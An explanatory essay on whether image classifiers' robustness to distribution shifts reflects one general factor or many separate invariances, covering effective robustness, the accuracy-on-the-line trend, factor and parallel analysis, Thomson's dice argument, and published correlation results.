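# Is Robustness to Distribution Shift One General Trait or Many Separate Invariances?

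## Robustness to a distribution shift and the two explanations

An image classifier is a program that learns from labeled pictures to name what a new picture shows. Researchers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly. They usually take the test pictures from the same source as the training pictures, and accuracy on such pictures is called in-distribution accuracy. In practical use, pictures seldom match the training source that closely. The camera may be older, the weather may be worse, or the picture may be a drawing. A distribution shift is any such difference between a model's training data and the data on which people later test or use it, and the model's accuracy on the changed data is its shifted accuracy. Robustness, loosely, is the ability to keep working after a shift.

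Models that cope well with one distribution shift often cope well with others, and there are two main explanations. The first is that a single underlying cause, such as more varied training data, makes a model better at handling every shift. The second is that each shift tests a separate ability, and robustness is only a collective name for these abilities. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, complained that people tend to treat robustness as "a single scalar property like accuracy" without checking that it behaves like one.

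### Four distribution shifts

Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and from test sets that differ from it in some way. The mildest departure is a new test set meant to replicate the original. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues returned to Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the original test pictures, took images from a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They sampled 10,000 of the accepted pictures to make a set now known as ImageNet-V2. Although they tried to change nothing, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across the models they tested. Some of that fall may come from how they selected pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later estimate that the fall is 3.6 points after correcting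 for statistical bias.

Sketches are a much bigger change. A sketch of a goldfish, for example, keeps its outline but not its orange color. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,000 black-and-white images, 50 per class, collected by searching Google Images for "sketch of" plus the class name and then cleaned by hand.

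Noise and blur degrade a picture's quality without changing its content. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage to the ImageNet test photographs, including random noise, motion blur, fog and heavy file compression, each at five levels of severity.

The fourth example concerns backgrounds. Insects in photographs tend to sit on leaves, so a classifier can score well by treating foliage as a sign of "insect". This is a spurious correlation, meaning a relation between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but can fail after a shift. To test for it, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures, of the same class in one version and of a random class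 in another. Both versions carry the same cut-and-paste artifacts, so the difference in accuracy between them comes from the background.

These shifts differ in kind as well as size. In-support shifts mostly change how often familiar kinds of input appear, while out-of-support shifts introduce inputs that the training data could not have contained, such as sketches for a model trained only on photographs.

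### Scoring robustness, and the accuracy trend

The simplest robustness score is shifted accuracy. Another is the accuracy drop, which is in-distribution accuracy minus shifted accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) describes two hypothetical models that these scores rank in opposite orders. Model A has 80 percent in-distribution accuracy and 75 percent shifted accuracy, while Model B has 90 percent and 76 percent. B has the higher shifted accuracy, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for A. Taori and colleagues would call A more robust, but B is still the better choice for a user who only wants the most correct labels on the shifted images.

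The trouble is that B started out as the better classifier, and better classifiers usually do better on changed data too. To know whether 76 percent is impressive for a model of B's quality, one has to know what ordinary models of that quality achieve. For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues found that a straight line describes this closely:

shifted accuracy = 1.11 × in-distribution accuracy − 20.2 points

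For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods and random forests to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy under the shift against its in-distribution accuracy. The points fell almost exactly on a line for several re-collected test sets, satellite images from later years and foggy pictures. For ImageNet-V2, the line accounted for 99.6 percent of the variance among 219 models. Training a model for longer, changing its settings or giving it more data of the same kind almost always moved it along the line.

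The line is straightest when both axes are rescaled. In raw percentages, the formula above predicts an impossible accuracy below zero for any model that scores under about 18 percent on the original test. Researchers therefore convert each accuracy x to its logit, ln(x / (1 − x)), or to the closely related probit (the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution). Both stretch the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. Rescaling matters at the extremes. A pre-neural method in the study by Recht and colleagues scored 35.1 percent on the original test and 24.1 on the new one. The raw line predicts 18.8 on the new test, so the method looks unusually robust. A logit-scale line through two of their neural networks, one weak and one strong, predicts about 26, which makes the method look slightly fragile.

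Miller and colleagues also worked out a simple case in which the trend has to appear. Let the inputs of two classes form two round clouds in a space of d dimensions, with centers at μ and −μ and spread σ. A classifier that cuts the space with a flat boundary through the origin, at right angles to a unit vector θ, has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift shrink the centers by a factor α, push them a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiply the spread by γ. Then

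probit(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(in-distribution accuracy) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ)

The slope α/γ depends only on the shift, so it is the same for every classifier. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d and all classifiers lie near one line. A classifier can be far from that line only if its training carried information about Δ. Miller and colleagues note that pretraining (training on a large, broad dataset before the task of interest) might provide such information.

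In real data, in-distribution accuracy and accuracy after a shift do not always fall close to a line. On slides of breast tissue from a hospital outside the training set, models with 95 percent in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 percent, which is guessing, to 95 percent. With plain random noise on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the line explained only 44 percent of the variance. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data together with irrelevant features can even reverse the relation, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse after the shift. The relation also does not seem to hold for every accuracy measure. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examined shifts in how labels are distributed across data sources and found that in-distribution accuracy for the worst-served group poorly predicted the same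 measure on shifted data.

Where the line does hold, it supplies the third score. Effective robustness is a model's shifted accuracy minus the shifted accuracy that the trend of ordinary models predicts from its in-distribution accuracy. Taori and colleagues, who introduced it, write it as

ρ(m) = shifted accuracy(m) − β(in-distribution accuracy(m))

where β here stands for the fitted trend. The table applies the ImageNet-V2 line to the invented models A and B and to two real networks that Recht and colleagues tested, the early AlexNet and the much later PNASNet-large. The raw line is good enough in this range. The first three columns of figures are in percent or percentage points, as are the rest.

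| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Accuracy drop | Predicted by the trend | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 | 68.6 | +6.4 |
| B (invented) | 90.0 | 76.0 | 14.0 | 79.7 | −3.7 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 42.5 | +1.5 |
| PNASNet-large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 71.8 | +0.4 |

B has higher shifted accuracy than A but does worse on the other two scores, and its 76 percent shifted accuracy is less than an ordinary model of its quality would reach. The two real networks show how the accuracy drop can mislead. PNASNet-large loses less accuracy than AlexNet, but this doesn't show that it is more robust, because both networks sit close to the line and a slope above 1 guarantees that better models lose less. In a similar check on a different image benchmark, *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger models had higher shifted accuracy,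 which their in-distribution accuracy was enough to explain.

Effective robustness can rise when a training change lowers both in-distribution and shifted accuracy, so a higher value doesn't always mean a better model. It also depends on which test set counts as in-distribution. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test set, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when a YFCC test set was used instead. A model tends to score low on a test set from a source it wasn't trained on, so the trend predicts a low shifted accuracy, which the model then exceeds. The paper proposed predicting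 shifted accuracy from accuracy on both test sets. In a similar comparison on a re-collected CIFAR-10 test, this cut the apparent effective robustness of ImageNet models from 3.9 points to 0.6.

### The two explanations

Suppose we have a table of scores for many models on many shifts, with a row for each model and a column for each shift. Effective robustness is the best score to use, because shifted accuracy tracks in-distribution accuracy on many shifts. Columns of raw shifted accuracies would therefore be correlated even if robustness did not exist as a separate trait.

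The common-factor explanation holds that one underlying cause raises or lowers a model's robustness to all shifts together. As an equation, the score r of model m on shift s is

r(m, s) = λ(s) × F(m) + e(m, s)

F(m) is the factor, an unobserved quantity with one value per model, which researchers estimate from the correlations between columns. λ(s) is the loading, the strength of the relation between scores on shift s and the factor. The remainder e(m, s) is everything else, including chance. A model with F = 2 would gain 6 points from the factor on a shift with loading 3 and 2 points on a shift with loading 1. Any table fits this equation if the remainders can be arbitrarily large, so the explanation has content only because it also assumes that the remainders are small, that they are unrelated across shifts, and that F reflects something real in the model or its training.

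The separate-invariances explanation starts from a list. An invariance is the property that a prediction, or a relation between variables, stays the same when something specified changes; a classifier that gives the same answer for a color photograph and its gray copy is invariant to color. If there are K invariances that matter, the simplest version is

r(m, s) = w(s, 1) × v(m, 1) + … + w(s, K) × v(m, K) + e(m, s)

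Here v(m, k) is 1 if model m has invariance k and 0 if not, with values in between for partial cases, and w(s, k) is how much shift s depends on that invariance. Most of the weights are zero. The shift to sketches would depend on invariance to color and texture, and the shift to pasted backgrounds on invariance to surroundings. Miller and colleagues reasoned this way about one exception to their trend. Pretraining on ImageNet moved models off the line for animal photographs taken by automatic cameras in new places, but left them on it for satellite images. They conjectured that pretraining on ImageNet gives models some invariance to camera viewpoint, which is of little use when every picture is taken from directly overhead.

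If a new shift loads positively on the common factor, the common-factor explanation predicts that models will rank in roughly the same order on it as on the old shifts. It does not predict how large the gaps between models will be, because nobody knows a shift's loading before testing some models on it. Under the separate-invariances explanation, even the order is predictable only to the extent that the new shift depends on the same invariances as the old ones, so the best model on blur and noise could be the worst on sketches.

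The other prediction concerns a training change aimed at one shift, such as adding blurred pictures to the training data. If the change acts on the common factor, every shift should benefit in proportion to its loading. With a loading of 1 for blur and 3 for sketches, for example, a one-point gain on blur would come with a three-point gain on sketches. If the change supplies one invariance, only blur and the shifts that share that invariance should benefit. A single gain confined to blur would not refute the common-factor explanation, since it could belong to the remainder, but if many training changes had similarly narrow effects, the factor would explain little.

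High correlations between shifts cannot settle whether robustness is one trait or many, because separate invariances can produce them too. Suppose five models are trained on a small dataset and five on a large one that happens to teach invariance to both texture and camera angle. Every model then has both invariances or neither, so scores on sketches and on oddly angled photographs correlate perfectly, and a single factor accounts for all of them. An eleventh model, trained on the small dataset plus drawings, would break the pattern if it improved only on sketches.

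Which explanation is right can affect the choice of a model. Suppose a wildlife agency has three candidate classifiers, with scores on blur, noise and a re-collected test set, and plans to put cameras in a forest unlike any in the training data. If all three models lie on the trend line and the forest follows a similar line, the agency can pick the one with the highest in-distribution accuracy. The explanations matter when one candidate scores above the line. Hendrycks and Dietterich averaged their 15 corruptions into one figure and expected that progress on it "should indicate general robustness gains", because the corruptions are many and diverse. That is sound if there is a common factor, since averaging cancels the remainders and leaves an estimate of F, which also affects accuracy in the forest. If the invariances are separate, the average measures robustness to image damage and may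 not predict accuracy on unfamiliar vegetation. The agency would then do better to photograph the forest, label a few hundred pictures, and test the candidates on those.

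## How correlations between test scores are turned into factors

Researchers look for factors in robustness scores using statistical methods from psychology. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence influenced all of their marks. The same method works for classifiers, with models in place of children and shifts in place of subjects.

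### From the table to the first component

Models' scores vary more on some shifts than on others, so researchers start by standardizing each column. They subtract the column's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which gives every column a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then, for every pair of columns, they compute the correlation by multiplying each model's two standardized scores, adding up the products, and dividing by the number of models minus one. Each correlation lies between −1 and 1. The correlation matrix is a square grid of these correlations, with 1s on the diagonal. For four shifts, it contains six different correlations, one for each pair.

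The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix show how strongly scores on different shifts vary together. If each shift is given a weight, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, each model has a weighted sum of its standardized scores. The weights that make this sum vary most across models define the first principal component, and the variance of the sum is the first eigenvalue. Each later component has the largest variance among the weighted sums that are uncorrelated with all earlier components, until there are as many components as shifts. Since each shift's standardized scores have a variance of 1, the eigenvalues add up to the number of shifts. Dividing the first eigenvalue by that number gives the share of variance that the first component explains.

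If every pair of p shifts has the same positive correlation r, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (p − 1)r and each of the others is 1 − r. Four shifts that correlate at 0.5 have a first eigenvalue of 2.5, or 62.5 percent of the variance. Four uncorrelated shifts still have a first eigenvalue of 1, or 25 percent, so the share is hard to interpret without knowing how many shifts were included.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied these steps to the scores of 19 language models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. The first eigenvalue was 4.50 out of 5, or 90 percent of the variance, and the second was 0.35. The first component's weights all lay between 0.44 and 0.46, so it was almost a plain average of the five standardized scores. In batteries of human mental tests, the first component typically explains 40 to 60 percent of the variance.

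### Comparison with shuffled scores

A table of pure noise also has a first component. The eigenvalues of its correlation matrix average 1, so the largest is above 1 unless the columns are exactly uncorrelated, which almost never happens in a finite sample. Applying the old rule of keeping every component with an eigenvalue above 1 would therefore produce a factor from noise.

Parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965, sets a better threshold. According to *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017), Horn simulated unrelated data with the same variances as the real data and kept a component if its eigenvalue exceeded the simulated average. Many later users prefer the 95th percentile, and a popular version shuffles the real scores instead of simulating new ones. The researcher shuffles the blur scores among the models, then separately shuffles the sketch scores, and so on. Each column keeps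 its values, but a row no longer belongs to one model, so any remaining correlation is due to chance. The researcher repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, computing the eigenvalues each time, and keeps the first component if its real eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled first eigenvalues. The second and later components are tested in the same way until one fails.

Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved that in large tables parallel analysis almost always selects the factors that stand clearly above the noise, provided that each factor affects more than a few columns. It can miss smaller factors, especially when there are few columns, because a shuffled column keeps all of its variance, including the part that came from the factors, which makes the noise look larger than it is. Tables of shifts usually have few columns, and the method is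 likely to miss an invariance that matters for only one or two shifts.

A large first factor makes this worse. Suppose blur and noise correlate at 0.9, sketches and paintings correlate at 0.9, and every correlation between the two pairs is 0.7. The eigenvalues are 3.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The second component reflects a real difference between image damage and drawings, but its eigenvalue of 0.5 is well below the value of about 1 that shuffled tables give for a second eigenvalue, so the researcher would report one factor. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) notes that existing versions of parallel analysis remain sensitive to large signals in this way.

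To look for smaller factors, one can subtract the first component from every column and correlate what remains. When Krakauer did this, two pairs of tests still had clearly positive correlations: competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). The correlations between the remainders averaged −0.24, which Krakauer took as a sign of specialization beneath the general factor. That average is weak evidence, because the subtraction itself produces a value close to it. When the first component weights the five tests nearly equally, each model's five remainders must add up to almost zero, and five columns that cancel this way have correlations averaging about −0.25. The two positive pairs are more informative, although 19 models is a small sample.

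### Components and factors

People often use "component" and "factor" interchangeably, but they come from different methods. A principal component is a weighted sum of the scores, so it includes some of what is peculiar to each column, even measurement error. Factor analysis instead fits the equation for the common-factor explanation, with remainders that are uncorrelated across shifts. The factor then has to account only for what the columns share. For standardized scores and one factor, the equation implies

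correlation(s, t) = λ(s) × λ(t)

for any two shifts s and t, and λ(s)² is the share of the variance on shift s that comes from the factor. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, imply a correlation of 0.45.

### Removing in-distribution accuracy

Because of the accuracy trend, the first component of a table of raw shifted accuracies will mostly be in-distribution accuracy. To remove it, researchers fit a line for each shift that predicts the score from in-distribution accuracy, subtract the prediction from each model's score, and analyze the residuals. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues did this for 39 image classifiers in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), then ran a parallel analysis with 1,000 shuffles. The residuals are close to effective robustness, but effective robustness uses a trend fitted to ordinary models, while Djolonga and colleagues fitted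 the line to all 39, some of which had trained on much more data. Unusually robust models pull such a line toward themselves, so their residuals understate how robust they are.

Suppose that each of four shifts correlates with in-distribution accuracy at 0.9 and that the shifts have nothing else in common. Every two shifts then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the first eigenvalue is 3.43, and the first component explains 86 percent of the variance. It would be easy to announce a robustness factor here, but the factor is only accuracy. The correlation between shifts s and t after regressing out accuracy a is

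(r(s, t) − r(s, a) × r(t, a)) / √((1 − r(s, a)²) × (1 − r(t, a)²))

which is zero in this case, since 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0. All four eigenvalues become 1 and the factor is gone, as it should be.

Now suppose that a real common cause, such as richer learned features, improves accuracy on all data, shifted or not, and that it correlates at 0.9 with the score on each shift and at 0.95 with in-distribution accuracy. The shifts again correlate at 0.81, and the first component again explains 86 percent of the variance. After regressing out in-distribution accuracy, the correlations fall to 0.29 and the first component's share to 47 percent, so the regression has removed most of the evidence for the common cause. If in-distribution accuracy tracked the cause perfectly, the residual correlations would be zero, and the table would look the same as if the shifts shared nothing but accuracy.

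This worry is realistic because some training changes improve everything together, as Djolonga and colleagues found with larger pretraining sets. A factor that remains after the regression is good evidence that models share something beyond accuracy. If no factor remains, a common cause may still exist, but it must act mostly through accuracy. I would want to see the analysis done with and without the regression, because someone choosing a classifier may not care whether a good score after a shift comes from general quality or from robustness in the narrow sense.

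The same ambiguity arises with other variables. Krakauer regressed out each language model's release date, since later models tend to be better at everything, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. Release date is a proxy for many improvements in training, so some of the lost 13 percentage points could reflect a common cause.

The scale of the scores also affects the factors. The relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted test sets is closest to linear after a logit or probit conversion. If a researcher fits a straight line to raw percentages that follow a curve, the weakest and strongest models will lie on the same side of the line for many shifts. The residuals for those shifts will then correlate, and the researcher can mistake the effect of the curve for a robustness factor.

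### Thomson's objection to Spearman

Even a perfect analysis leaves a deeper problem, which psychologists debated a century ago. Spearman accepted that some abilities matter for only one test and that "group factors" matter for several, but he claimed that one general factor also matters for all of them. His evidence was a pattern in the correlation matrix that he called a hierarchy. When he arranged the tests in order, the entries in any two columns were proportional, apart from sampling error. A single factor produces this pattern because each correlation is the product of the two tests' loadings on that factor. Spearman argued that group factors alone could not produce it, since tests that shared a group factor would correlate highly and all other pairs hardly at all.

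Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, pointed out that this argument assumes group factors do not overlap. To show what happens when they do, he replaced mental abilities with dice. Each of ten imaginary tests was a set of dice, and a boy's mark on a test was the total they showed. Thirty-six of the dice counted toward two to five tests each, and another 109 counted toward one test each. The expected correlation between two tests is the number of dice they share, divided by the square root of the product of their sizes. Two tests with 20 and 21 dice, five of them shared, have an expected correlation of 5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.244.

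Thomson and his students threw 5,220 dice to produce test marks for 36 imaginary boys. The marks met Spearman's criterion for a general factor, although no die counted toward every test. Thomson calculated that even 1,000 boys would not have been enough to distinguish his correlations from those of similar tests with a real general factor. He wrote that, as far as the mathematics went, the existence of general ability was "an entirely open question".

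### Six invariances that look like one factor

Thomson's idea carries over to robustness, and a smaller example than his is enough. Take four shifts, W, X, Y and Z, and six invariances, one for each pair of shifts. Across models, the six invariances vary independently of one another, each with a variance of 1. A model's score on a shift is the sum of the three invariances that the shift needs:

| Shift | WX | WY | WZ | XY | XZ | YZ |
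|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each score is the sum of three independent quantities, each with variance 1, so its variance is 3. Any two shifts share exactly one invariance, so the covariance of their scores is 1 and the correlation is 1 / √(3 × 3) = 1/3. The correlation matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 1/3 everywhere else.

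Each row of this matrix adds up to 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2, so the first component weights all four shifts equally and has an eigenvalue of 2. The other three eigenvalues are 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 each. The eigenvalues add up to 4, so the first component explains 50 percent of the variance, which is typical of human intelligence tests. With enough models, every eigenvalue of the shuffled table is close to 1, so parallel analysis keeps the first component and rejects the second.

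Factor analysis gives the same answer. A one-factor model needs loadings whose pairwise products are all 1/3, and a loading of √(1/3) ≈ 0.577 on every shift satisfies this exactly. The factor accounts for a third of the variance on each shift. (The component's share is larger, at half, because the component also absorbs some of the variance peculiar to each shift.) Yet each invariance affects only two of the four shifts. Testing more models would not expose the mistake, because the one-factor model fits the true correlations perfectly.

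In a second world, the scores have a real common cause. Each score is the sum of one quantity shared by all four shifts and two quantities specific to that shift, again all independent and with a variance of 1. Each score has a variance of 3, any two scores have a covariance of 1, and the correlations are again all 1/3. If the quantities are normally distributed, the two worlds produce identical distributions of scores, so no statistic from the table could be used to tell them apart. For other distributions, statistics that capture more than correlations might in principle reveal a difference, given enough models.

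Changing one invariance does tell the two explanations apart. Suppose a training change raises invariance WX by one unit and affects nothing else. Scores on W and X rise by one point each, while scores on Y and Z stay the same. Under the other explanation, raising the shared quantity by one unit raises all four scores by a point, and raising one of the remaining quantities raises a single score, so no single change raises exactly two. The training change has to be narrow for this test to work. A much larger and more varied training set might improve all six invariances, which would raise all four scores, just as a common cause would. The training changes that best distinguish the explanations are therefore often not the ones that improve models the most.

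Regressing out in-distribution accuracy can remove a factor of this kind. Suppose that accuracy in the example is the sum of all six invariances and an unrelated quantity with a variance of 3. Accuracy then has a variance of 9 and a covariance of 3 with each shift, so the regression subtracts 3 × 3 / 9 = 1 from every covariance between shifts, which reduces them all to zero. The factor disappears from the corrected table even though the six invariances have not changed.

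### Objections to the overlap argument

Thomson chose his dice carefully, and the six-invariance example is also specially constructed, with every pair of shifts sharing exactly one invariance. Spearman objected to Thomson's prearranged dice. Thomson replied that many other arrangements would also pass Spearman's tests, so passing them could not show which kind of cause was responsible.

Thomson later proposed a model that needed much less deliberate matching of tests. He supposed that the mind contains many small elements, called bonds, and that each test draws on a random fraction of them. If two tests draw on fractions p and q, their expected correlation is √(p × q), which has the same form as a product of two loadings, √p and √q. Similarly, if robustness to each of four shifts depended on a random third of several thousand small invariances, robustness to any two of them would correlate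 at about 1/3, without anyone choosing which invariances each pair shares. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived this model for modern psychology in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*.

Tredoux (2025) argues in *A Gaggle of g's* that the bonds model explains very little. If any bond can contribute to any test, then each bond is already a small piece of general ability, and the model has assumed a general factor instead of showing how to do without one. I think this objection has some force for robustness too. If shifts depend on thousands of tiny invariances, and every practical training change alters hundreds of them, then every change will slightly affect performance under every shift, and the separate-invariances explanation will make nearly the same predictions as the common-factor explanation. The distinction matters when the invariances are few or separable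 enough that someone can change one without changing most of the others, which we can't determine from the correlation matrix.

### Which models are in the table

The correlation between two test scores depends on which models are included, and a different collection of models can even reverse its sign. Suppose one group of classifiers is trained on a small dataset and another on a large one. In standard units, the first group averages −1 on both of two shifts, and the second averages +1 on both. Within each group, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and correlate at −0.5, so models that are good on one shift tend to be worse on the other. Pooling the groups gives a correlation of +0.7, because the difference between the groups is large compared with the trade-off within each.

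Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such a case in the relation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy. They used the hospital slides of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients on which Miller and colleagues' trend had broken down. They took ten networks pretrained with different random seeds and froze all but the last layer of each. They then retrained that layer for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), using ten new seeds for each network. For a given network, more epochs usually brought slightly higher in-distribution accuracy and lower accuracy on slides from the new hospital. A training method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features made the pattern clearer, because it produced models with a wider range of accuracies.

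The inverse relation vanished when Teney and colleagues plotted only the classifiers trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks on one graph. The points formed a nearly vertical line, with similar in-distribution accuracies and widely scattered accuracies under shift, much as an earlier large study had found. Teney and colleagues also found inverse relations on four of five further datasets. Researchers regress out in-distribution accuracy before factor analysis, so if its relation to accuracy under shift changes sign with the choice of models, the residuals change too, and so does any factor computed from them.

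The correlation matrix can be very different depending on whether the models in the table differ in random seed, architecture or training data.

The correlation matrix can change without any change inside the models. Krakauer found that on four of the tests, the first component's share of the variance was 92 percent among language models released from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64 percent among those released after September 2024. But the later group contained only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is far too few for a matrix of four tests. Recent models also score close to the maximum on the older tests. When scores on a test vary little, chance accounts for more of the variation, which tends to weaken the test's correlations with other tests. In the five-test table, removing DeepSeek V3 alone rotated the first component by 5.6 degrees, compared with an average of 1.9 degrees for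 removing any one model.

Related models also cause a problem for parallel analysis, because shuffling treats the rows as independent. The 39 classifiers of Djolonga and colleagues came from 12 groups, and members of a group often share an architecture or a training recipe. Six versions of one network that all do well on blur and sketches provide less evidence than six unrelated networks would, but shuffling gives them the same weight. The threshold is therefore too low, and a quirk of one or two families can look like a general robustness factor. Shuffling whole families, or keeping one model from each, would be a stricter test but would leave only a dozen rows. Djolonga and colleagues cautioned that their results on how much information each robustness score adds beyond ImageNet accuracy depended on the size and composition of their set of models.

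## What factor analyses of image classifiers found

Three studies from 2020 and 2021 compared how image classifiers perform under many distribution shifts, and their results seem contradictory. Djolonga and colleagues found a single dimension of robustness beyond in-distribution accuracy. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, sorted 40 kinds of image corruption into six groups and found that robustness to one group hardly correlated with robustness to another. Taori and colleagues found correlations ranging from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on which two shifts they compared.

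### One component among 23 scores

Djolonga and colleagues gave each of their 39 classifiers 23 robustness scores. Some came from ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-C. Others came from ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects at odd angles in cluttered scenes, and ImageNet-A, which contains ordinary photographs that standard networks had misclassified. The rest came from two collections of video frames, which they scored by ordinary accuracy and by a stricter measure that counts a frame as correct only if the classifier also gets the ten frames on each side of it right. They left out adversarial examples, pictures with tiny changes calculated to make a classifier fail.

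Before any correction, all the scores ranked the models in much the same order. After the researchers regressed out ImageNet accuracy, only the first principal component passed the parallel analysis, leaving what they called "approximately one statistically significant dimension".

This result favors the common-factor explanation. Pretraining data are a plausible source of the factor, since they differ greatly among the 39 models. But a single component can have several causes, as Thomson showed with dice.

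Another reason for caution is that the paper describes a straight-line regression and mentions no logit or probit conversion. A straight line fits badly on ImageNet-A, at least. Taori and colleagues found that networks weaker than ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, score close to chance on it, while above that level each extra point of ImageNet accuracy brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. If other scores curve the same way, part of the component could come from the curvature.

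Second, 39 models is a small sample for 23 scores. In random data of the same size, the second eigenvalue averages about 2.4, so a real second factor has to be fairly large to be distinguished from chance. Suppose the first component explains half the variance of every score, and three of the scores also share an invariance that makes their residuals correlate at 0.6. The factor for that invariance would have an eigenvalue of 0.5 × (1 + 2 × 0.6) = 1.1 in a large sample, and somewhat more in a small one. Parallel analysis would be unlikely to detect it unless at least six scores shared the invariance.

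Two other analyses in the paper help interpret the component. In one, the researchers trained a simple program to guess which of the 12 groups a model came from. Most robustness scores hardly improved the guesses when used alongside ImageNet accuracy. The scores that helped most came from new photographs and video, and the best pair was ObjectNet and one of the video sets. So for these models, scores on damaged copies of ImageNet pictures mostly repeated the information in ImageNet accuracy.

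The other analysis tested whether robust models also adapt well to new tasks. Average robustness correlated at 0.73 with performance on 19 new tasks after brief retraining on 1,000 examples of each. Average robustness minus ImageNet accuracy correlated at only 0.12 with that performance, so the robustness models had beyond their accuracy did little to predict how well they would learn a new task.

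### Artificial and natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers, including 78 standard models with no special robustness training. They fitted a logit-scale trend to the standard models and used it to compute each model's effective robustness. They then correlated effective robustness to artificial shifts, which alter existing pictures, with effective robustness to natural shifts, which use unaltered pictures. They excluded the standard models from these correlations because those models have almost no effective robustness by construction.

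The table gives some of the results. "Attacks" means adversarial examples, and "stylized" means ImageNet pictures repainted in other textures. "Worst frame" is the strict video measure. The figures for individual corruptions are for the versions saved as image files.

| Artificial shift | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet video | YouTube video | ImageNet video, worst frame | YouTube video, worst frame | ImageNet-A |
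|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Average of attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.70 | −0.12 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.64 | −0.60 | 0.04 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
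| Stylized | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.31 | −0.02 |

No artificial shift correlates highly with all the natural ones. Robustness to adversarial attacks predicts consistency across video frames but does not predict robustness on ImageNet-V2. Brightness has the highest correlation of any artificial shift with ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, but one of the lowest with worst-frame video. Fog and JPEG compression are the hardest pair to explain with one positive factor. Models that do unusually well on JPEG compression also do well on worst-frame video, while models that do unusually well on fog do badly there.

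Networks trained on adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one worst-frame measure and 4.9 on the other, and they probably account for much of the 0.84 and the 0.70 in the table. The gain was of doubtful use, because adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had lower worst-frame accuracy than the plain network, by an average of 8.5 points on the ImageNet video and 0.7 on the YouTube video.

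The low correlations in the ImageNet-V2 column are poor evidence that ImageNet-V2 tests a separate ability, because current models have little effective robustness there to compare. Across all the models, it ranged only from −1.35 to +2.09 points, while some models trained on extra data gained up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. With 10,000 test pictures, the sampling error of a single accuracy near 70 percent is about 0.46 points, although part of it cancels when models are compared because they all see the same pictures. The small differences between models on ImageNet-V2 are therefore partly chance, which keeps the correlations low.

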